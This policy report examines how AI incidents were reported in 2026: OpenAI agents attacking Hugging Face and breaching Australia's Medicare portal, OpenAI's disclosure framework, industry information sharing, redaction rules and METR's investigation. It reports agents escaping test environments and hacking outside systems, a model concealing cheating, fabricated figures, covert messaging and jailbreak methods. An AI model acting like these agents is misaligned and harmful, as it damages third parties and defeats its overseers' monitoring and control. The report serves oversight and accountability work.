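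OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July, ten days after the attack began, and promised a technical report. That report, released in August, traced the agents' behaviour back to May, more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The company could perhaps have prevented the attack if it had recognised the significance of that behaviour at the time. But SB 53's reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, and odd behaviour inside a research environment would rarely qualify as one.

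Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials concluded the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The text of the Act supports that conclusion for three of the four categories, because there were no reported injuries and no sign of a billion dollars in damage. The deception category is more debatable. The agents got around OpenAI's controls in a test of hacking, not a test designed to make them deceive OpenAI. Someone would still have to show that they used deception against the company and that the episode revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

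If the attack had qualified, a 15-day deadline from 20 July would have ended on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's public statement. A shorter deadline would have made no difference in California because the attack didn't fit the definition. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

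The EU Code could have required OpenAI to report the incident within five days if it was a serious cybersecurity breach within the Code's scope. But OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype the company did not intend to release, and how far the AI Act covers such models is unsettled. It also isn't clear whether OpenAI told the AI Office. In September OpenAI said it was working with dozens of government agencies, and The Next Web asked whether the AI Office was one of them.

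Some American officials learned about the attack from the news and then had to ask for evidence. Fifteen states demanded that OpenAI preserve its records. A one-page incident report could have given officials the information sooner.

### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the Medicare breach and another four to report it. These dates come from the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws mainly on emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament on 23 November.

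| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | While researching medical spending, an OpenAI agent enters the Medicare statistics portal and retrieves some data that is not public |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after searching past tests and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public |
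| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, tell Australia's signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline |
| 17 September | Advisers to the responsible minister learn of the breach |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it |
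| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |

At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his testimony that OpenAI's staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. Kwon called this a mistake and said the company would now notify those affected even if it didn't fully understand what had happened.

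Four weeks is a long time to leave a government unaware of a security flaw in its website, and OpenAI could have sent a two-sentence warning on the first day. Wanting to check the facts first is understandable, because a false alarm would waste an agency's time. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. Australian officials rated the incident as low impact.

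No rule clearly required a report to anyone. The breach caused no injuries and nothing close to a billion dollars in damage, so SB 53 would apply only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Nothing in the published timeline suggests that it did. The EU Code doesn't clearly apply either, because the model was unreleased and the government system it entered was outside the EU. According to a briefing for the Australian minister, the breach had no regulatory implications, but the government later began considering whether it had broken Australian law.

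A 15-day deadline running from 12 August would have made the report due on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. A designated recipient would also have helped, because the email went to a general inbox and the news then took nine days to reach the AI Safety Institute, the government body with the most obvious expertise. On 18 September the agency's security chief suggested contacting OpenAI to agree that neither side would announce the breach alone. Such an agreement might have given officials time to fix the portal, but the suggestion also shows that telling a government doesn't guarantee that the public will hear soon afterwards.

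OpenAI has since reported at least one incident much faster, alerting the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. Kwon attributed the speed to monitoring that now raises an alarm during tests. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

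### OpenAI's framework for its own incidents

OpenAI began writing its own disclosure rules after outsiders revealed an incident it had kept quiet. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then confirmed the agents were its own and promised a reporting framework within weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company had not disclosed the episode earlier because it did not consider the posts a security incident and had already reported similar behaviour.

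The framework came out on 16 September with accounts of six other incidents, as Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported. All six are cases of misalignment:

- an unreleased model added instructions to ignore its normal limits to 27 of the summaries it wrote to keep track of long tasks;
- during training, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote themselves instructions to hide mistakes from users;
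- a model used someone's exposed access key without permission, failed to find the figures it wanted, and invented them;
- an unreleased model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it as a source;
- models in separate training tasks exchanged messages through an internal software store;
- a group of agents uploaded a workbook to a public website after OpenAI had told them to use only local files.

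Some of the six incidents were months old when OpenAI published them. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates that include 25 May, 9 July and 9 August, so the delay before publication ranged from 38 to at least 114 days. OpenAI cautioned that the six were not a complete list and did not show how often models misbehave, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*.

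Any OpenAI employee can now flag a suspected incident, and senior safety and alignment staff decide what to do with it. They put each case on one of three tracks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. A larger investigation can take longer, particularly if it involves another organisation. The company is willing to publish before it has fixed the problem, which should make reports much faster than in the summer.

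However, the open-ended track is most likely to apply when an agent has broken into someone else's system. The Medicare breach would probably have gone on that track, and none of the six published cases mentions it, although OpenAI had emailed the Australian agency six days earlier. Kwon's later promise of immediate notice fills an important gap, because the victim needs a private warning right away even when public disclosure can reasonably wait until the weakness is fixed.

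OpenAI also gives priority to cases that teach researchers something new. These include new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety, according to the statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). This is a sensible way to choose examples for other developers and researchers, but a poor way to decide what the public should know. A government would want to know about the tenth agent to break into its website, even if the method was familiar and taught researchers little.

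The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI can change it. The company describes it as a first step towards an industry standard and is preparing proposals for reporting incidents to the US government, according to *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express. OpenAI reported incidents months after they happened, as Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had done.

### Under-reporting and vague triggers

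A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident doesn't make the company look for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to search its old records. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models review about 50 petabytes of data, and it had notified more than 100 organisations of security incidents. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had examined hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government website. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they identify incidents, but it doesn't require searches on this scale.

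The company then decides whether an event meets the legal definition. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its published framework under SB 53, staff assess and investigate a possible incident, then determine whether any law requires a report. If the company decides not to report an event, officials receive no report and can't check that decision.

One of the six September cases shows how much room there is for judgement. The unreleased model wrote itself instructions that included ignoring OpenAI's rules and concealing that it had cheated on a task. That could count as deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring, and it apparently happened in training, not in a test designed to provoke it. But careful lawyers could disagree about whether it showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The public cannot know whether OpenAI filed a report with California,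 because such reports are confidential.

California's first yearly summary could therefore be almost empty, and readers might conclude that there were few incidents in 2026. When Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November, he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News. His figure and OpenAI's count of more than 100 organisations measure different things, and neither measures how serious the incidents were. But if the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold, most of the others probably did too.

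OpenAI has since suggested a clearer trigger. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants the state to require monitoring of frontier models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Legislators would have to add a reporting duty, but the description would fit both the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, and an engineer could apply it without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. It probably wouldn't cover the German wiki incident, because there may have been no security to bypass.

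A wider definition of an incident would bring in many minor reports, and the Office of Emergency Services might struggle to read them all. Medicine regulators accept this problem because a pattern across many side-effect reports can reveal a danger that no single report would. Several reports of AI agents searching for passwords could reveal a danger in the same way.

Any change to the kinds of incident SB 53 covers would have to come from the Legislature. The Department of Technology reviews the Act's definitions each year, but that review concerns which models and developers the Act covers, as set out in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*.

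Companies may also stay quiet because they fear being sued. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping from their test environment before July, and a detailed incident report could help prove a claim like that. Immunity would be a bad solution because it would protect careless companies along with honest ones. Legislators could instead reduce penalties for companies that report promptly and increase them for those that conceal an incident. A company that stays quiet also risks someone else disclosing the incident first, as Hugging Face and the researchers who found the wiki posts both did before OpenAI went public.

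### Whether incidents change system cards

If a regulator finds that a medicine plausibly causes a new side effect, it can make the company add a warning to the leaflet. SB 53 has no similar rule for system cards. It requires a new transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model, and discovering a fault doesn't modify the model. Business customers of GPT-5.6 Sol have good reason to want to know that copies of the model planned to hide mistakes from users, but the Act doesn't require OpenAI to add this to the model's card.

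The EU's rules come closer. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits to considering at least every six months whether its Model Reports need updating, and it must revise them if a model's capabilities change materially or new connections to other software raise the risk. These reports go to the AI Office, so customers might never see a revision.

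Developers have revised their cards to correct mistakes in the documents or the tests. Anthropic has fixed a risk rating and a test budget, and OpenAI has revised Astra's health scores. But no developer appears to have revised an existing card because of an incident. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack probably had no card to revise, since OpenAI never meant to release it.

Incidents have more influence on the next card. OpenAI designed one of its tests for GPT-6 Astra after the Hugging Face attack and reported the results at release. But it left out at least one relevant incident if, as The Indian Express reports, the six September cases had not appeared before. The model that generated instructions for itself to ignore its limits belonged to the Astra family, and OpenAI discovered the behaviour 25 days before it released GPT-6 Astra. Customers who relied on the card could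 not learn about it until 13 days after the release, and then only if they noticed a separate announcement. OpenAI could have informed them by adding a dated note to the card with a link to the incident report.

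## What developers tell one another

Developers train their models in similar ways, so a weakness in one model often exists in others. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, may work on several companies' models. A criminal banned by one company can also open an account with another. OpenAI claims that every major AI lab has identified the problem behind the Hugging Face attack. If so, the labs could have learned from one another's tests.

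Developers also have reasons to withhold information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Noam Kolt and nine colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, lists four. A report could reveal a developer's trade secrets to competitors, damage its reputation or expose it to lawsuits. The developer also can't be sure that its rivals will be equally open, so it may take these risks alone. A joint agreement helps most with this last problem.

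### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt a model's training data;
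- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate models, including who is behind them and how they work;
- "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act without human direction.

Before the agreement, the Forum tried out briefings on material that members had already published. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for example, the Forum alerted researchers at the other companies. The agreement also covers unpublished findings. If one member discovered that splitting a question about a pathogen into ten innocent-looking ones got past its filter, it could give the prompts to the other members. They could then test their own models and fix their filters before an attacker found the same trick.

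The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which members may use information they receive, including designing safety tests, strengthening safeguards and creating training data to fix known safety gaps. All nine concern safety and security, so a company shouldn't use a rival's findings to make its own products more capable. That limit would be hard to enforce, because engineers can't forget what they've learned about how a rival's model gained a capability.

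In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. Its *Progress Update* adds that the Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The Forum says the exchange is secure and confidential and protects intellectual property, but it has not explained publicly how a warning gets from one company to another.

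Outsiders can't tell how much the members share. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three public updates between March 2025 and May 2026, but none gives the number of warnings, which companies sent them or how long they took to arrive. The Forum claims the sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it doesn't name any. In May it promised more updates, but the Forum's *Publications* listed none by September.

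A member could also share minor jailbreaks and keep its most embarrassing findings to itself. The public doesn't know, for example, whether OpenAI warned the other members about its agents' odd behaviour before the Hugging Face attack. The Forum has good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, but it could publish a yearly count of warnings and the typical delay without helping attackers.

Companies outside the Forum, such as xAI and DeepSeek, are not part of the agreement. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers. Until it does, a weakness that its six members have fixed may remain in another company's model that millions of people use.

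### Competition law

Competition law limits what rivals can agree among themselves, and companies are unsure where the limits are. In spring 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect unauthorised distillation. Distillation means training a new model on an existing model's answers, which often costs far less than building one from scratch. The companies argue that copies may lack the original's safeguards. They also have a commercial motive, since US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American labs billions of dollars in profit each year. Even so, people familiar with the effort said doubts about competition law were limiting what the companies shared.

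For most technical warnings, those doubts seem exaggerated. In a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies could generally share technical details of threats and defences, as opposed to information about prices, output or business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis from October 2026, suggests this statement as a model for AI. By that standard, a company could safely send a rival a jailbreak, but it would be much riskier for the two to agree to delay their next models. Capabilities of concern are harder to classify, because a warning that an unreleased model can break into well-protected systems also gives competitors information about a future product.

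AI companies have asked for much more freedom than they need to share jailbreaks with one another. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson replied that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the combination could protect the biggest companies from competition. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves room for safety cooperation and offered to meet with any lab that had a concern.

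The argument continued in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether such cooperation needed special protection. New guidance from officials would help, but it wouldn't stop private lawsuits. One suit already accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow AI progress, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). A cautious company lawyer may therefore still advise sharing as little as possible.

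### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes voluntary information sharing from formal incident reporting and from incident response. The table applies these terms to the Hugging Face attack.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | At any time | After an event that meets set criteria | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
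| Who | Developers, researchers, governments and civil society, in any direction | Usually a company to an authority | The company's own teams, with outside help if needed |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Official oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |
| Hugging Face example | Warning other developers that agents may attack systems outside a test | Filing a report with a regulator, if its rules cover the attack | Cancelling exposed passwords and keys |

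The Forum argues that mixing mandatory reporting to regulators with voluntary sharing between companies makes each work badly. If the law required a report on every odd result, officials might miss the serious ones. If telling a rival about a problem also obliged a company to report it to a regulator, companies would tell their rivals less. The Forum therefore wants a precise definition of a reportable incident and prefers voluntary channels for near misses and early warning signs.

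The Forum's members would have to comply with any reporting law, so they have an interest in keeping it narrow. The Forum's concern about too many reports is reasonable, but the voluntary channel it prefers for near misses is limited to its members, so governments wouldn't necessarily hear about them. In 2023, the UK government wanted companies to report near misses to it. Sharing a problem with rivals also shouldn't excuse a company from an existing duty to report it.

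The Forum also wants reporting deadlines to leave time for thorough analysis, because a rushed account may be wrong. Allowing that time makes sense for a final report but not for a first warning, as OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach shows.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a separate standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. They are considering modelling it on the organisation through which the US financial industry regulates its brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* adds that the body would set rules for how developers report safety incidents. The three companies haven't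 decided who would join, and some people in the industry worry that it could shut out competitors, especially developers of open models.

### Reporting to governments and rivals together

In 2024, Kolt and colleagues proposed a broader system in which developers would report to governments and to one another. Its main rule is that competitors receive information about dangers and defences, but not about how a company builds its models.

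| Information | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Training methods, computing power, planned training runs, current and expected uses | Government |
| Risks and harms | Safety test results, incidents, near misses, signs of dangerous capabilities | Government, participating developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, security standards, customer screening | Government, participating developers, independent experts |

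For biological risks, a developer would give the government a list of all its biology training data. Other developers and outside experts would learn how well the model performed on tests of dangerous biological skills, and which hazardous papers the company had left out of the training data. The experts would also advise governments on what to ask for. Kolt's team admits that the categories overlap. A new way to make a model follow instructions is a safety measure, but it may also improve the product, so a company could argue that its rivals shouldn't see it.

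Only developers that contribute information would receive any from the others. This rule would give companies a reason to join and stop them from benefiting without taking any risk. But a new company with a small safety team may have little to contribute and still badly need warnings. A better rule would send urgent warnings to every developer whose model might be affected and reserve more detailed lessons for contributors.

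For a voluntary system, Kolt's team suggests that each company pay a deposit and get it back in stages as long as it takes part in good faith. Good faith is hard to judge when nobody else knows what a company has found and withheld. If reporting became compulsory, the team would add penalties for false reports and protect companies from liability arising from their participation. A narrow version of that protection could block lawsuits over sending a warning while still letting victims sue over the carelessness that made the warning necessary.

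### Government as a go-between

A government can aggregate or anonymise what companies send it, then pass on the lessons without naming the companies, as the UK government suggested in 2023. For example, if officials learned that the same jailbreak works on four companies' models, they could warn the whole industry without identifying the four. This could also ease worries about competition law, because rivals would not have to exchange the underlying details directly.

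Aggregating companies' results does little to hide each one's result when only a few companies are included. Suppose a government publishes the average success rate of an attack on two companies' models, and the average is 30%. A company that knows its own rate is 10% can work out that the other's is 50%. With six companies, it could work out only the average for the other five.

Kolt's team warns that removing names may not keep developers anonymous, because readers may recognise a developer from the tests it used. The team would anonymise reports only for other developers and experts. Governments would still see the names, since they may need to question the company or inspect its safeguards. Officials would also need the technical skill to recognise an important warning, secure systems to store it, the authority to act on it and enough independence to do so impartially.

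The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for a similar arrangement in the United States, with a centre where AI companies could share and analyse information about threats, as cybersecurity companies regularly do. Hindustan Times reports that the administration intended the centre partly to help companies deal with unauthorised distillation.

### Promises in safety frameworks

Companies' published promises to share information vary widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment, scored twelve companies on their commitments to share information with other developers and governments. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 90%, Amazon 75%, Google DeepMind 50% and OpenAI 10%. Seven of the twelve scored 25% or less, often because they wrote that they "may" or "aim to" share something.

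Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than the company's basic protections. It also promised to share certain findings about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks with bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. Google DeepMind listed the kinds of information it would share but was vaguer about who would get it. It aimed to inform "appropriate government authorities" if a model reached one of its danger thresholds and posed a "material risk to overall public safety". Google DeepMind would decide which authorities were appropriate and whether the risk was material, and it set no deadline for informing them.

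A precise version might read: "Within five days of finding that a model has reached one of our danger thresholds, we will send the test results and our planned safeguards to the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. We will also tell the other members of the Frontier Model Forum which capability we found." An outsider who later learned when the company made the finding could check whether it had kept this promise. A large developer covered by California's SB 53 would also have to keep the promise by law, which gives company lawyers a reason to prefer "aim to" over "will".

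The scores measure what companies promise in writing, and a company may share more or less than that. OpenAI scored 10%, but it belongs to the Forum and has confirmed that it shares information about distillation there. Some scores may also be out of date, because Anthropic released a new version of its framework during the assessment.

### Published threat reports

Some developers publish reports on people who have misused their models. Allison-Hope and Wallace describe one that Anthropic published in September 2026. Its cases include a surveillance system in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards, work in China on software for suppressing air defences, and guidance software for conventional weapons in Yemen. Anthropic wants these reports to help other developers, governments and security teams recognise and stop similar activity.

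A public report reaches companies outside the Forum and lets outsiders see exactly what a developer has told its rivals. It may also help another developer that receives thousands of suspicious requests decide which to examine first. But the developer publishing the report chooses which cases to include, and it has an incentive to pick those in which it caught the culprit. It also has to leave out details that would show offenders how it found them. Other developers can learn from the report what kind of misuse to look for, but they may need a private warning with account details and prompts to find the same people on their own services.

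## What is kept out of public reports, and who may check it

Besides detection methods, developers leave out of public documents details that would help people misuse a model, trade secrets, and test questions that would lose their value once published. They often call all of this "sensitive" or "proprietary", but who should be kept from seeing the information, and for how long, depends on the reason for withholding it.

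### Four reasons for withholding information

A biology test might describe the step at which most attempts to grow a dangerous virus fail, and how to get past it. That information will stay dangerous as long as the biology stays the same, so a developer has good reason never to publish it. The developer can still publish the model's score on the test. Others can also help judge what is too dangerous to publish. SecureBio checks material against an existing collection, the BioTIER refusal set, or consults academics, civil society groups and governments.

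Security details are often dangerous only for a while. For example, attackers can use a jailbreak until the developer fixes it. After that, a full description may help other developers more than it helps attackers, so the developer can delay publication and say when it will publish. It may need to keep other details secret for longer, such as what triggers an alarm in its monitoring system.

Trade secrets matter mostly to competitors. A company can reasonably keep its training methods from rivals, and therefore from the public, but it has little reason to keep them from a regulator that must protect confidential information. Many of these secrets also lose their value as newer methods replace them.

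Test questions may need to be kept from the developer as well as the public. A company that has an evaluator's answers could train its next model on them, even by accident. SecureBio therefore withholds solutions and scoring details from companies, even for tests it runs on their behalf, and bars them from training on any part of its tests.

Suppose the company behind Heron, the invented model that fell under both California and EU law, tests whether it could help a novice with dangerous virology. With its safeguards off, Heron answers 61 of 100 questions correctly, while human experts average 40. With the safeguards on, it answers only 2, but a tester finds a jailbreak that raises this to 23. Before the test, the company had decided that it would need stronger protections if Heron scored above 50 with the safeguards off. It could report the result in four ways.

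| Reader | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Regulator | Heron scored 61 with safeguards off. Experts scored 40, and our threshold was 50. Safeguards cut the score to 2, but the attached jailbreak raised it to 23. We will fix this by 14 May and test again. We attach all transcripts and an account of the training method that probably caused the high score. |
| Evaluator | You can use Heron with and without safeguards. We attach our questions, prompts, settings and the jailbreak. Please also use questions of your own, and do not show them to us. |
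| Deployer | Heron refuses most requests about dangerous viruses, including some from legitimate laboratories. Attackers can sometimes get past the safeguards by uploading long documents. Until 14 May, allow uploads only from users you have identified. |
| Public | Without safeguards, Heron scored 61 on our virology test. Experts scored 40, and our threshold for stronger protections was 50. We added those protections, but a tester partly overcame them. We will describe the weakness once we have fixed it. An outside evaluator has checked the full results. |

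The public version leaves out the questions, the jailbreak and the training method, each for a different reason. It includes the scores and the threshold because none of the four reasons justifies removing them. The regulator, which has a fuller version, can ask why the company released Heron before fixing the jailbreak.

### What SB 53 allows a company to redact

California's SB 53 allows a frontier developer to redact documents it publishes under the act when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe in the published version what kind of information it removed and why, unless the description would itself cause the harm that the redaction is meant to prevent. It must keep the unredacted information for five years. Illinois has copied the rule almost word for word.

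The word "necessary" should prevent a company from removing a result just because it is embarrassing. But no official approves the redactions, and an outsider can't tell whether they were necessary without seeing the redacted text.

A company can also avoid redactions by writing less. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments, and a summary can omit a fact without showing that anything is missing. Heron's developer could write that it had assessed biological risk and added suitable protections, without mentioning the 61, the 50 or the 23, and it would have no redactions to justify. The ban on materially misleading statements might still apply, but someone would first have to find out what the summary left out.

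METR's investigation of OpenAI, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), shows how redactions can be more informative. METR, a non-profit evaluator, examined the attack on Hugging Face and wrote the report, which OpenAI had the right to redact. On the first page, METR confirms that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

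According to one of those notes, OpenAI removed some context about how it trained and used the main model, to protect intellectual property. Another marks the removal of some figures from METR's description of the length of the agents' transcripts. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets so that readers wouldn't mistake them for quotations. It also left out search terms that named outside services not yet publicly linked to the attack.

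The missing context about training matters most, because anyone who wants to know whether other models might behave the same way would start there.

### Outsiders who can see more

If the public can't see the evidence, it has to rely on someone who can. The table compares four arrangements.

| Who checks | Access | Who pays | Who publishes | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes in the UK and US | Models, sometimes before release, by agreement with the developer | Taxpayers | The institute or the developer, subject to their agreement | Either side |
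| SecureBio | Models before release; it also asks for versions without safeguards | The developer covers the costs of some tests; SecureBio accepts no funding for others | SecureBio, after removing hazardous or confidential material | Either side |
| METR at OpenAI, 2026 | Transcripts, messages and staff, but not the main model | METR, apart from free use of OpenAI's models | METR, after OpenAI's redactions | Either side |
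| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | All material reasonably necessary for the audit, without redactions | The developer | The developer | The developer chooses the auditor but can't refuse an audit |

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies, so they don't need developers' money. They can also work with security agencies on tests that involve classified information. But both started with voluntary agreements and no legal power to demand access to a model. AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra produced some of the least flattering results in OpenAI's system card, which suggests voluntary testing can work, but a developer that disliked such results could offer less access next time. The European Commission is in a stronger position because EU law allows it to evaluate a model without the developer's consent.

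To strengthen their position, SecureBio and other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of private outside testers, wrote a common standard called AEF-1. Under SecureBio's version of the rules, it chooses its methods, controls its conclusions and never accepts money that depends on the result. If its access was too limited to judge a model properly, it says so in its public report. When disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, so that the company can't present SecureBio's findings out of context.

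Under these terms, a developer can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information but not a bad score. OpenAI had the right to remove anything from METR's report that wasn't already public, so SecureBio's terms give a company less opportunity to remove something inconvenient. A developer that doesn't like them can hire another evaluator or choose not to hire one.

### Attestation

An attestation is a statement by an outsider who has seen the withheld evidence and confirms that it supports a published claim. The STREAM standard accepts one in place of sensitive details about a biology test. METR's redaction statement is a limited attestation because it covers the importance of what OpenAI removed, but not the accuracy of OpenAI's own account of the attack. METR didn't see that account before publication, and checking it was outside the investigation's scope.

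An attestation is only as useful as its description of what the outsider checked. An evaluator that wrote "We have reviewed Heron's safety testing and found it satisfactory" would tell readers almost nothing. It could instead write: "We read all 100 questions and the transcripts from both runs. The scores of 61 and 2 are correct. We repeated the jailbreak, but we have not tested the company's fix. The company paid us a fixed fee and removed nothing from this statement."

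Companies sometimes vouch for their own evidence. OpenAI confirmed to METR that the transcripts it supplied were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction. Retrieving the files directly from OpenAI's systems would have given METR stronger evidence, but it couldn't do this and had to ask OpenAI for each set of data.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI and METR agreed on terms on 29 July, 16 days after the attack ended. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

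The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI asked for one of them, which was whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. METR could not investigate the unauthorised message boards that OpenAI's agents had been using in training since May, or the agents' further break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

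The agreement also left out several questions that a regulator would probably ask. METR didn't assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how much damage the agents had done to security, or whether the company's planned fixes were adequate. It didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

METR first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps in its draft report, OpenAI invited it back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which it had already seen. These came from agents that a simple search had identified as using the main message board. METR estimates that it ended up with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on that board. If the investigation had ended after two days, its conclusions would have depended on a much smaller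 sample that the company had selected.

Three people could not read about 1,300 transcripts in six days. Each person would have had to read 72 a day, and many ran to millions of tokens. METR therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI raised the limit on how much text the agents could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which METR's staff could only partly check.

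METR's reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis is a serious weakness, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR found that its AI analysts often accepted the point of view of the agents they were studying. For example, one attacker had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive. METR didn't catch the model lying, but it couldn't rule this out. It also acknowledged that it couldn't have done the investigation in the time available without AI help.

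The Decoder reports the kinds of access that METR thinks a thorough investigation needs. At OpenAI, METR had some of them.

| Access needed | What METR had |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved, to see whether the behaviour happens again | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
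| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar incidents | None, because training was out of scope |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the attack, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it also meant METR couldn't test whether the model would do the same thing again.

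OpenAI redacted METR's draft report and commented on it. In response to the comments, METR made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. METR also acknowledged that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. METR stands by its conclusions and praises OpenAI for its openness.

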